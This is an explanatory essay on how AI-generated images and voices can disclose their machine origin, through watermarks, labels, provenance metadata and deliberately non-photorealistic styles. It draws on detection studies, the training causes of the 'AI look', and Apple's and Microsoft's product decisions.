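# Should AI-Generated Content Look Machine-Made by Design?

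## The ways content can show that a machine made it

Generative AI systems produce pictures, video, speech and text, known as synthetic content. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, such tools have reached anyone with a phone, and much of what they make could pass for a photograph, a voice recording or a person's own writing. Governments, companies and researchers have responded with various schemes for showing where this content came from. Most of the schemes attach something to the content, such as a logo, a notice, a hidden pattern or a signed record in the file. A less common idea is to change the content itself, so that a synthetic picture looks drawn and a synthetic voice sounds mechanical. The choice among them depends on who can read each sign and how much of it remains after people have shared the content a few times.

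### What a generator does with a request

Most picture generators are diffusion models. Meyer describes how they work in *“Platform Realism”. AI Image Synthesis and the Rise of Generic Visual Content*. In training, the model processes many examples of pictures dissolving into random noise and learns to reverse the process. From billions of pictures paired with text from the web, it also learns which visual patterns go with which words. When a user types a request (a "prompt"), the model starts from random noise and removes it gradually, steering each step towards patterns that fit the words, until a coherent picture remains.

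An AI image generator does not record light from a scene as a camera does. In Meyer's example, a generator prompted for a sunny park returns one that "existed nowhere and never", made up of patterns associated with parks, afternoons and sun. Yet the result is a grid of coloured pixels in an ordinary file, just like a photo saved by a phone. There is also commercial pressure against any visible difference. Meyer calls realism "the holy grail of AI image synthesis", which companies promise with each update and many customers expect.

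Generators leave accidental traces. According to *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a generator's statistical fingerprint depends on its weights (the numbers that training sets) and its sampling procedure, so it changes with every release, and online resizing and compression weaken it. Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, Yao (2026) considers a detector that scores pictures from 0 (generated) to 1 (photograph), and a forger who may edit generated pictures within set bounds. The detector's margin is the average score of real photographs minus the highest average score the forger can reach. Yao proves that the largest margin any detector can guarantee equals the statistical distance between real photographs and the closest imitation that the forger's edits allow. If the edited fakes can match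 the statistics of photographs, no detector can guarantee a margin above zero. Yao's image experiments do not measure this distance directly, so its size for present generators remains an open question.

*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which accuracy often approaches chance as generators improve. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports better results. Its 1,664 participants judged 20 portraits each and told real faces from faces made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 with 85.2% accuracy on average. The cues they named most often included texture and a painting-like look. However, they still misjudged about three portraits in twenty, even though they knew some were fake, and among phone users accuracy fell by roughly six percentage points for every ten years of age. The portraits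 also came from models available in July 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. A dependable sign of origin therefore has to be added deliberately.

### Where a sign can sit

Suppose someone generates a photorealistic picture of a flooded hospital and posts it with a caption saying it is AI-generated. Another user takes a screenshot, crops it to just the picture, and reposts it without the caption.

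When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, an AI-generated picture of a wrecked waterfront hospital got tens of thousands of shares and likes on X, and the New Zealand Herald ran it in a news story before removing it, as the Miami Herald's *After Hurricane Melissa, a flood of damage* recounts. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, traced the earliest version it could find to an account whose biography read "Real disasters. AI visuals". Because the disclosure was on the account's profile, it didn't stay with the picture as it spread.

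A sign that a machine made the content can be in its style, in a notice that people can read, in the signal itself, or in the file. Screenshots affect the two forms of notice differently, so each has its own row in the table.

| Sign | Who can read it | Does a screenshot remove it? | Must the viewer act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Anyone who sees or hears the content | No | No |
| Notice: visible badge | Anyone who notices it | No, but cropping or blurring can | No |
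| Notice: label | Anyone who sees the labelled post | Yes, if the screenshot takes in only the content | Usually not |
| Signal: invisible watermark | Software with the right detector | Often not | Yes, unless a platform checks first |
| File: provenance metadata | Software that reads the format | Yes | Yes, unless a platform checks first |

**Style.** A work has stylistic legibility when people can tell from its look or sound alone that a machine made it. Photorealism works against this, because a photorealistic generated image or video could pass for a camera recording. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes such content as imitating "the stylistic exactness of a photographic or film capture". A drawn style is any visibly non-photographic style, such as cartoon, illustration or sketch.

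A drawn style is different from stylistic legibility, though the two are easy to confuse. If the flooded hospital were a cartoon, everyone who saw the bare repost would know that no camera had recorded it, but not that a machine had drawn it, because people draw cartoons too. The picture would probably fall outside the EU's legal definition of a deepfake, which covers content that would falsely appear authentic. A drawn style therefore prevents the most damaging mistake, which is taking the picture for a record of an event. But it also invites false alarms, in which people take a human-made item for a machine-made one, and illustrators would bear most of those.

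**Badges and labels.** A badge is a visible mark laid over the content itself, like a logo in the corner. Meta puts one on the photorealistic images its AI generates, and Snapchat overlays a small ghost icon, according to *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026). A badge stays on every copy of the content until someone removes it. The Miami Herald found that some of the fake Melissa videos reached social media with the badge cropped or blurred. Badges are also easy to forge. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns that people may trust a forged badge and never check better evidence.

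A label is a notice that a publisher or platform shows beside or before the content. It can be longer and more exact than a logo, but it is attached to the post rather than the content. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes recommendations that labelled content should keep its label when others share it on the same platform, but these don't cover content copied to another platform. *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online* (Elmas, 2025) reports that a storm video carried an AI label on TikTok and then circulated on Facebook as the real hurricane. Some platforms also have no stated policy. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-generated content.

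An invisible watermark is a pattern built into pixels, sound or word choice that a detector can find but people do not notice. Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file, often with a cryptographic signature, of how someone made and edited it. Both are machine-readable marks, meaning signs of origin that need software to read. Fábrega and colleagues read 49 legislative and policy documents from the United States and the EU and found the word "watermark" used for hidden patterns, visible marks, metadata and sometimes all of these at once, so two people who agree that AI content needs a watermark may mean different things.

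OpenAI adds both metadata and a watermark to the images that ChatGPT generates. The metadata follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, and can record which tool processed a file and when. The watermark is Google's SynthID. Using both makes sense because a screenshot drops the metadata, while the watermark is in the pixels and may survive. Heavy cropping or compression can still destroy the watermark.

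In the hospital example, a watermark might well survive the screenshot, but people scrolling past wouldn't know it was there unless they checked. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* tells users to upload the image to Gemini, the company's assistant, and ask whether Google AI made it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google is bringing the same check to its search tools and the Chrome browser, which makes checking easier, though a person must still doubt the picture first. A negative result settles very little. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's checking tool draws no firm conclusion when it finds no mark, since marks can be lost, and at launch the tool covered only OpenAI's own output.

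Platforms could check for hidden marks themselves and add a label that everyone sees, but in practice they do so unevenly. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a test in which only 61% of uploads carrying standard provenance signals received a label and platforms commonly stripped the signals after upload.

All of these signs depend on coverage, the share of synthetic items that carry a given sign of origin. Google says it has watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, but calculating coverage would also require knowing how many synthetic images and videos exist.

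### Three separate questions

Public debate tends to conflate whether a machine made something, whether what it shows is true, and whether it harms someone even though it deceives nobody. Signs of origin bear only on the first question, and they answer it imprecisely. A Google spokesperson told Full Fact that a SynthID mark meant someone had "generated or modified" an image with AI, and that the company could not confirm how or to what degree. A real photograph cleaned up with an AI tool may therefore carry the same mark as an entirely invented scene.

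Knowing whether a machine made an image or video does not settle whether the claim attached to it is true. Hurricane Melissa did damage Black River Hospital in Jamaica, so the claim that circulated with the picture was partly right even though the picture was fabricated (satellite images show a different layout and surroundings). Full Fact checked a compilation of 16 clips that supposedly showed Melissa hitting Jamaica and found that 15 of them were months or years older than the storm. One, which showed winds destroying a building, had been on YouTube since 2020. A search for signs of machine origin would not have caught that deception, because the false information was in the caption.

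Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, base a general objection on this gap. They argue that disinformation depends on the intention to deceive, and that whether a work is synthetic has no bearing on its accuracy. They would replace the bare "AI-generated" tag with a short statement of what the AI did and who checked the result. This is persuasive for a research paper whose authors used a model to tidy the prose. It is less persuasive for the hospital picture, because the origin of a documentary-looking picture affects how much reason there is to believe it. A picture offered as a record of an event is evidence only because a camera was there, and a viewer who learns that there was no camera loses that reason to believe it, whatever happened to the building.

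Signs of origin cannot prevent harm that doesn't depend on deception. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, examine sexual images of real adults made without their consent. Many of the tools that produce these images stamp them "AI-generated" or "FAKE", and viewers can often tell without a label. One maker suggested that the women shown could point out that the image was faked. Ding and Suresh respond that such images still cause mental and physical harm, damage reputations and drive people out of online spaces. They cite a study of public attitudes in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make them seem less wrong. The title of *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), an analysis of such images on the social network X, is a request addressed by name to the platform's AI model. Anyone who reads a request like that beside the picture already knows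 where the picture came from.

### The argument over stylistic legibility

When the style of the content shows that a machine made it, everyone can notice without a detector or prior suspicion, and the sign survives screenshots and lost captions. *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that labels cannot keep up with the many forms speech takes, so the sign has to work in any language and in a clip one second long. It proposes that all talking machines use a ring modulator, the effect behind the robot voices in old films and television. Lorusso's *AI Images and Sketchy Realism* gives a further reason to mark pictures through their style. People see a photorealistic image as a finished product even when it ought to count as a rough sketch, and a sketchier look would better show how little work may have gone into it.

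However, making content look machine-made can make it less useful. Hospital managers planning a flood drill might want a realistic picture of their own corridor under water, and a cartoon would be less helpful. Users appear to mind even marks they cannot see. Fábrega and colleagues report that 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would stop using it if its text carried a watermark. Survey answers are a weak guide to behavior, and OpenAI now watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU. Still, an obvious machine-made look imposes more on users than a hidden watermark does. Apple's image generator at first offered only drawn styles, but the company later changed that policy.

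The other objection is that a machine-made style would appear only in content from people willing to use it. Schneier on Security concedes that scammers will not comply, but replies that most synthetic speech will come from a few large companies, which could. That may be right about volume, but it doesn't follow that these companies account for most of the harm. Ding and Suresh count nearly 200 "nudifying" programs built on openly available models, outside any large company's control. Partial adoption might also make things worse through implied authenticity, where people believe unmarked content more because they expect synthetic content to be marked. If every compliant generator drew cartoons, a photorealistic fake from another source could look more trustworthy than it does now. Germani and Spitale warn of the same problem with labels, since audiences who read "unmarked" as "safe" may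 relax where they most need to be careful.

Much depends on whether a company makes the style a default, which users can override by asking for something else, or a restriction, which they cannot change. The Jamaican hospital picture had passed through a mainstream company's AI tool, and the earliest account Full Fact found was open about using AI, so this was hardly a case of a determined criminal with private software. A default that made pictures look drawn might have stopped it. But an account devoted to "AI visuals" of real disasters could well have asked for realism, and then only a restriction would have made a difference.

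## Where the recognisable "AI look" comes from and why it fades

Many people could describe the typical AI picture, with its smooth skin, glossy light, strong contrast and centred subject. Nobody designed this look as a disclosure, but it often works as one because some viewers can tell from it that a machine made the picture. If the look were dependable, photorealistic generators would already have some stylistic legibility. Its dependability rests largely on its causes, most of which are training choices that a developer can change.

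### What the look consists of

Goree's *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?* analyses a picture that the image generator Midjourney made from the one-word prompt "Armadillo". The animal stands in the centre, the borders between foreground, background and sky divide the frame almost exactly into thirds, the colours are all muted yellows and blues, and even the dirt looks clean. Beginners in photography learn most of these rules. Goree also finds signs of them across large sets of images. When the images are averaged pixel by pixel, the Midjourney average has a blue band around the top third, where the sky would be, while the average of real photographs does not.

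Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, call these traits stylistic artefacts. Examples include waxy or shiny skin, very soft hair, people who look like models at a photoshoot, and scenes lit like a film. The paper distinguishes these from mistakes such as extra fingers, slack guitar strings or shadows that fall in different directions. Developers have good reason to fix a six-fingered hand, whereas the gloss is partly what the models were trained to produce.

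The look is strongest when the user doesn't specify a style. The media theorist Lev Manovich calls this default look a "house style" (cited in Deliège, Marlot and colleagues, 2025, *How Good Is the Machine at the Imitation Game?*).

### How training produces it

Part of the smoothness may come from diffusion itself. Goree suggests that the models remove fine, irregular texture along with the noise. Real photographs contain a lot of this detail, while the Midjourney images Goree discusses contain very little. This would explain the clean dirt and poreless skin, but not the centred subjects or flattering light.

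The training data explains more of that. Before training, developers use software to discard web pictures that seem poor. The best-documented filter is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that estimates how attractive people would find an image. It comes from LAION, a non-profit that compiled 5.86 billion pairs of images and captions. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a set that the predictor had filtered. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited the predictor. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored 4.5 or more, but only about 625,000 scored at least 6.5, the threshold that researchers commonly use for high quality.

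Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes had the highest median scores, between 5.87 and 5.97. Illustrations had a median of 5.36, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Edouard Cortès's street scenes had a median of 7.09, compared with 5.51 for Picasso's works. The ratings behind the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, and many of the top-scoring web images come from sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. A generator trained on images selected this way therefore learns from many that hobby photographers admire. Developers now disclose little about their data, so it is hard to know how much current generators depend on this filter.

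After this first round of training, developers often fine-tune the generator (train it further for a narrower goal) on human ratings, and this is probably where much of the gloss comes from. People cannot rate every picture that training produces, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how much people would like a picture as a response to its prompt. Typically they show people two pictures made from the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the reward model to predict the answers. During fine-tuning, the generator repeatedly makes several pictures for one prompt, the reward model gives each a score, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make pictures like the high scorers more likely.

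Training on human ratings can exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the glossier of two portraits. A generator that matched their taste would make glossy portraits about 60% of the time. But the reward model learns that glossy portraits usually win and scores them higher, so training pushes the generator towards making them nearly always, unless the developer limits how far training can change it.

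Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Edvard Munch's *The Scream* to illustrate what such scores measure. A reward model called HPSv3 gave the painting 5.23, while typical polished AI images can score around 10 to 15. A flower study by Renoir got 8.44 and a print by Peter Max 2.43. The researchers picked only a handful of artworks, and HPSv3 was not built to judge museum pieces, so the scores are weak evidence about art. They do show how far a picture can be from the average taste that the score represents, and fine-tuning moves a generator towards that average.

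To test what happens when a user wants something else, Guo and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 300 plain captions to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as blur or bad light. For a rewritten prompt describing a dim street with a barely visible red bus, HPSv3 gave 14.56 to a conventionally attractive picture and 11.89 to one that was as dim as requested, although it was scoring both against the rewritten prompt. Generators already tuned for aesthetics often produced attractive pictures whatever the prompt. Another reward model, VisionReward, has preferences close to the AI look. Guo and colleagues report that it overweights brightness, cheerfulness and a prominent subject, and may penalise muted colour.

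Oily skin needs a different explanation, because few raters would say they want it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces many flaws to reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Existing reward models overlook visual artefacts, so training does not discourage them. *PortraitGen* (2026) adds that this stage of training compares the generator's pictures only with one another, never with photographs, so if all the portraits have shiny skin, the highest-ranked one will too.

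### Training the look away

Both papers also suggest that the training loop that produced the look can remove it if the score is changed. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, adding a reward for pictures without artefacts improved realism and colour balance. *PortraitGen* adds a reward that directly penalises oily skin and other signs of AI.

Black Forest Labs (BFL), which makes the Flux generators, worked with the firm Krea on a version that, according to BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, overcomes the "oversaturated 'AI look'". Guo and colleagues report that the developers started from a raw version of Flux and tuned it to the Krea team's taste, because they thought that averaging everyone's preferences produced a compromise that pleased nobody. The new model is compatible with the architecture of the earlier FLUX.1 [dev], which suggests that the look came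 more from training than from anything unavoidable in the design.

These companies' products make the commercial motive fairly plain. BFL offers commercial licences for the model, and partner firms sell access to it. The company describes it as a base that customers can adapt, and reports that it does as well as BFL's closed FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests. Krea offers a newer model, Krea 2, for work such as interiors and facades, and advertises "aesthetic control". A furniture firm gains nothing if customers can tell at a glance that a picture of a sofa in its catalogue is AI-generated.

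Customers also object when pictures look less real. TechRadar compared Google's generator with ChatGPT after Reddit users complained that Google's images had become flat or cartoonish. The reviewer mostly preferred ChatGPT's pictures but thought the complaint was only partly fair. A company that deliberately moved towards a visibly artificial style could expect similar complaints.

Users can suppress the look themselves. With an early-2023 version of Midjourney, Kamali and colleagues made a portrait of Barack Obama more convincing by adding phrases such as "shot on Kodak" and "grainy" to the prompt. With Stable Diffusion, they used small add-on models to create wrinkles and other imperfections.

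The look has not vanished. In a comparison of recent generators from Meta, Google and OpenAI, Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers* found the pictures clean and usable but still like polished product renders. PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) quotes the content creator Jeremy Carrasco as saying that the "too glossy" and "too smooth" cues no longer worked with Google's November 2025 model. Both are probably right, since a casual request still tends to return something polished, but someone who asks for a bad phone snapshot can get one.

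### How well people can tell

Kamali and colleagues tested how well people could recognise AI pictures by their look and mistakes in 2024. They collected 149 real photographs and used Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion to make more than 3,000 pictures of similar scenes, keeping 450 that were not obviously generated at first glance. Visitors to a public website saw one picture at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. In the main phase, 37,568 people gave 539,749 answers. Excluding pictures that more than 90% of people got right, participants were correct on 76% of the AI pictures and 74% of the real ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

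Kamali and colleagues conclude that AI pictures become easier to spot as the scene gets more complex, but their averages only partly support this. Accuracy was 72.7% for AI portraits, 77.2% for full-length figures and 76.2% for posed groups, but only 73.4% for candid groups, the most complex type. The researchers suggest that portraits are hard because a blurred background and a simple pose leave few places for errors, and because photographers retouch real portraits too.

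The researchers compared kinds of artefact using 218 generated pictures on which accuracy was below 80%. Participants recognised 64.9% of those with a stylistic artefact, such as waxy skin, 65% of those with an anatomical one, such as a malformed hand, and 64.1% of those with a functional one, such as a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Among these harder pictures, stylistic artefacts were therefore about as useful a clue as the other two kinds. They were also quicker to spot than functional ones, since accuracy rose by only 11 points for stylistic artefacts when viewing time went from one second to unlimited, compared with 18 for functional ones. That is an advantage in a fast-moving feed, but after one second people still recognised only 60% of the pictures with a stylistic artefact.

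The experiment also showed that selection makes AI pictures harder to recognise. For 39 of the prompts, the researchers generated 482 more pictures and kept them all. The pictures they had originally chosen were harder to recognise than 84% of these. Someone who wants to deceive can choose pictures in the same way, so the look is most likely to be missing where viewers most need it.

People are worse at recognising images from newer generators. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that American adults recognised about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) also found 54% accuracy, among 165 people who compared real photographs with the most realistic of several attempts by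 Midjourney's seventh version. Most of these participants came from Pavão's own networks and probably knew more about AI than most people, which makes the result more striking.

Generators differ widely around the average. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, studied the kind of picture people submit in everyday disputes, such as damaged parcels, dented cars and spoiled food. They wrote descriptions of 200 real photographs, including flaws like poor lighting and clutter, and gave the descriptions to six generators. 136 people without forensic training judged 20 pictures each.

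| Generator | Maker | AI pictures that participants recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | Alibaba | 93.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | Tencent | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | Google | 62.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 52.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | Black Forest Labs | 51.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | Google | 48.5% |

In the 2024 experiment, the three generators were within about three points of one another on portraits, although the researchers' selection probably narrowed that gap. Here the gap is 44.5 points, and Google's two models alone are 14 points apart. Someone who learned to recognise AI pictures from Qwen's output would be close to guessing on Gemini's.

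The main evidence on the other side is the high accuracy that Kim and Kim found with portraits. Among phone users, those who relied on texture scored about 4 percentage points higher than others, and those who looked for a painting-like quality scored about 2.4 points higher, so the look still helped. The follow-up study, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), attributes the high score partly to a narrow and clean task with one portrait at a time. Participants had also practised on four pictures with the answers shown. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may be learning the signs as they see more AI pictures, but they can't test this with their data.

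*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can identify AI-generated text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance, and in six they concluded that people did. For images, three of seven estimates were clearly above 50%. One image study, which used landscapes, buildings and interiors, found 63.7% accuracy on AI pictures overall but only 29% on those from FLUX.1-dev, the Flux model that preceded the Krea version. A generator can therefore have a recognisable look in portraits while people still fail to identify its landscapes as AI-generated.

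The review probably makes people look somewhat worse at spotting AI-generated content than they are. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of participants and ignored how many items each had judged, which makes it hard for a small study to rule out guessing. The 30 studies had about 3,500 participants in total, and they don't include the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, which had more than ten times as many. Still, the studies that separate generators by age also suggest that AI-generated content is getting harder to tell from real content, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that this has happened since January 2025.

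Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, reports that training people to attend to the right cues nearly doubled their accuracy with faces. But the right cues change, so training on a cue such as waxy skin would need frequent revision. *AIGI-26* (2026), a collection of 253,200 pictures for testing detection software, covers 14 generators from 2025 and 12 from 2026, and its introduction describes artefacts that shift and become less conspicuous as generators develop.

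AI models that can interpret pictures can also detect the look. On the portraits from Kim and Kim's experiment, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8%, against 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait, but it also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. In the study by Tan and colleagues, four somewhat older models never labelled a real photograph as generated, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The models that did better were tested on older pictures, so these results don't settle how they would do on the newest ones. If only software can read a style reliably, the style has lost its one advantage over an invisible watermark, which is that people can recognise it unaided.

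### What a deliberate style would need

The accidental AI look cannot serve as disclosure, because no developer has committed to keeping it and several have worked to remove it. It will probably still make carelessly produced pictures recognisable for some time. A deliberate style would have to stay the same from one release to the next, even as the generator otherwise improved, so that people could still recognise it from what they had learned the year before.

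A deliberate AI look would also have to be shared across generators. The current look varies because each developer arrived at it separately, through its own data and raters, and viewers can't be expected to memorise 26 styles. A common style would need an agreement among competitors, and the first company to adopt it would lose customers until the others followed.

False alarms are the hardest problem for the accidental look, because it began as an imitation of photographs that people admired. A professional portrait can have the same soft light, smooth skin and blurred background. In a study by Tan and colleagues, participants mistook 35.8% of real photographs for synthetic ones, and human artists whose work looks polished face accusations of using AI. A deliberate style should use a feature that photographers and illustrators hardly ever produce, which rules out most of what currently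 makes a picture look like AI.

A developer that can penalise oily skin in a reward model can also reward a fixed visible texture or a particular way of drawing edges. But raters would probably mark such pictures down, as they do other pictures that depart from average taste. The developer would have to make the style a requirement that ratings cannot override, or the next round of fine-tuning would start to weaken it.

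## Images designed to look drawn or altered

Apple has come closest to requiring an unrealistic style. In June 2024 it announced Image Playground, an app that makes pictures from short descriptions. Fortune (2024) listed its styles as animation, sketch and illustration, with no photographic option. Two years later Apple announced a version that makes photorealistic pictures. Apple had explained the original limit at some length but barely explained the change, so much of the commentary on the reversal is guesswork.

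### Why Apple began with drawings

In front of a live audience the day after the 2024 announcement, the host asked several Apple executives why photorealism was missing. John Giannandrea, who then ran Apple's AI work, said that "you don't want to make it easy to make deep fakes". He added that there was no reason to offer realism in the first version, and that people could get it from plenty of other tools. The transcript on Podcast Search doesn't name the speakers, but The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence keeps AI-generated images playful to avoid deepfake risks* does.

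Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, talked more about confusion than abuse. Apple wanted pictures for fun, expressive messages, and nobody who saw one of Giannandrea on the moon would believe he had really been there. "We want to create no confusion on these points," Federighi said. In October 2024, discussing photo editing, he told the Wall Street Journal that people rely on photographs as "indicative of reality", according to BGR's *iPhone AI photo editing tools aren’t as good as rivals* (2024). BGR gives a similar reason for the drawn pictures, which let people express themselves while others could still tell the result from a photograph.

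A drawn style is better at preventing confusion than abuse. A degrading cartoon of a real colleague can still humiliate them, though an abuser can't pass it off as evidence.

Giannandrea was talking about the first version, and Apple never promised to keep the limit. The later change did, however, go against the reasons Apple gave in 2024.

### How the limit ended

Image Playground reached users at the end of 2024, and its restriction to drawn-looking images lasted less than a year. With iOS 26, the 2025 version of the iPhone's software, Apple connected the app to OpenAI's ChatGPT and added an option called "Any Style". AppleInsider (2026) notes that Apple then suggested on a support page that users ask for "a realistic image of a stork" for a baby shower invitation. The drawn look remained the default, but users could now get realistic images from ChatGPT without leaving the app.

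On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that its own model would make photorealistic pictures too, and iOS 27 brought the change to the public in September. AppleInsider reports that the three drawn styles remain as options. Apple also said that every generated picture will carry a hidden SynthID watermark (Apple, 2026). According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Brings Major Improvements to Image Playground*, pictures sent from the app under iOS 26 carried their label in the file name.

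Apple's stated reasons are thin. Its announcement describes "new powerful ways for users to bring their imagination to life" and credits a new model that runs on Apple's servers. Leslie Ikemoto, an Apple director quoted in PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026), called it a major upgrade. In these statements, Apple explains how it became able to make such pictures but doesn't mention deepfakes or say why the 2024 worry no longer applied.

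Weatherbed (2026), in *Apple is embracing the fantasy of AI photo editing*, infers that Apple moved to realistic images because it had adopted the SynthID watermark. Apple had previously marked its AI images with a metadata system that, as far as Weatherbed knew, no other major technology company used. SynthID is more widely supported, so Apple may have felt that other companies could now read its mark. This is plausible, but Apple also built its new models in collaboration with Google, which makes SynthID, so the watermark and the realism may simply have arrived together. A watermark also does not replace the drawn style, because only people who check for it will find it.

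Competition probably explains most of the change, though Apple has not cited it. eWeek's *Apple's Image Playground Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade Yet* (2026) reports that many people had dismissed the app because its cartoonish output couldn't compete with OpenAI's or Google's. AppleInsider says the change closed "a notable gap" with rivals. In TechRadar's *Congratulations, Apple Intelligence can now effectively generate fake images* (2026), the reviewer asks "This is what you wanted, right?" and blames the critics.

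The TechRadar reviewer watched a demonstration in which a user picked a friend called Phil from a photo library and asked for a picture of him decorating a cake. The app produced a realistic image of Phil working in a bakery, a scene that never happened, which is close to the confusion Federighi had promised to avoid. A developer who saw a similar demonstration in Apple's keynote objected on the company's forum. In a post titled *Generating Images of Real People Without Their Consent*, the developer argues that anyone who finds a photo of a person online could now create an image of that person doing anything, and asks Apple to at least display a warning.

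Apple did keep some limits in its separate Photos app. *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, an interview with Jon McCormack, explains that users can't erase the main subject of a photo, the software won't alter the subject's face, and a tool that invents scenery beyond the frame works only once, adding 25%. "A photograph is of something that actually happened," McCormack says. So Apple still treats photographs as records, but it now tries to protect them by restricting edits instead of by making its generated pictures look different from photographs.

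Apple showed that a very large company could release a product limited to drawn styles and explain the limit to the public in a sentence. The limit did not last once rivals offered realistic images. Apple gave no figures on how often people misused the drawn version or mistook its output for photographs, so nobody outside the company can say how much deception the limit prevented.

### Microsoft's portraits

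Microsoft tried a narrower limit with its assistant, Copilot. In September 2025 it began testing Copilot Portraits, animated faces that talk during a voice conversation. In a post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats*, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's AI division, said some users had asked for a face because it would make them more comfortable. Users chose from 40 ready-made portraits, and Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* describes each one as "intentionally stylized and not photorealistic".

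The announcement doesn't say that the style was meant to disclose anything. It mentions the style in the same sentence as "visual variety", and lists the safety measures separately: adults only, time limits for each session and day, and clear indicators that the user is talking to AI. The style plausibly served the same purpose as those indicators, but this is an inference. The portraits were also more realistic than the cartoon characters used in an experiment two months earlier. They had human faces animated with VASA-1, a technology from Microsoft's research division.

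Microsoft has probably shut down Portraits. According to its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, the company is closing Copilot Labs, which hosted the experiment, as it updates accounts from 18 August 2026. The page doesn't name Portraits, but it says Labs experiments will no longer be accessible. Microsoft says it is closing Labs to bring its early-access programmes together, a reason unrelated to how the faces looked. The test ran for less than a year with a limited group of users in three countries, so its end is poor evidence for or against stylised faces.

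### How a company builds a style limit

A company can restrict style at several points between the user's request and the finished picture. Outsiders could see only one part of Apple's 2024 limit, the menu of styles.

The simplest method is a menu of fixed presets. When the user picks "sketch", the software adds instructions or a small add-on model that steers the generator towards sketches. But the underlying generator may still be able to make photographs, so the result can look only partly like a sketch if the user's description strongly favours realism or the user supplies a photograph as a starting point. Microsoft's *Transparency note for AI Restyle in OneDrive* (2026), which covers a tool that redraws people's photos in preset styles, lists "style mismatches" and "incomplete transformations" among the tool's common errors. Microsoft avoided this problem with Portraits by making all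 40 faces itself, but a fixed set of faces doesn't help users who want pictures of other things.

A more thorough method is to train the generator only on drawn images, so that it has few photographic patterns to reproduce. It is hard to decide what counts as drawn, because some paintings and computer-animated films look almost like photographs. Software that sorts billions of training images will also let some real photographs through. Anyone who obtains the model's weights can train it further on photographs, and a small add-on model, like those Kamali and colleagues used with Stable Diffusion, could probably make its images more realistic. A company can prevent this by keeping the weights on its own servers.

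A model that only makes drawings also takes more work to maintain when the same company edits photographs. Apple's 2024 software already included Clean Up, which removes an object from a photo and fills the gap with realistic background. The host of the live interview pointed out that Apple obviously had the capability. Such a company has to maintain a separate model for drawings or restrict a model that can do both.

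Prompt filtering checks a request before it reaches the generator and blocks or rewrites words such as "photo" and "realistic". It takes little computation, but people can ask for realism without those words, for example with "shot on Kodak". Misspellings and other languages can also get past the filter, and one strict enough to catch them would also block innocent requests, like a cartoon of a photographer at work. One of the Apple executives said in the live interview that the company didn't want a huge list of forbidden words in its writing tools because it didn't want to be the arbiter of what people write.

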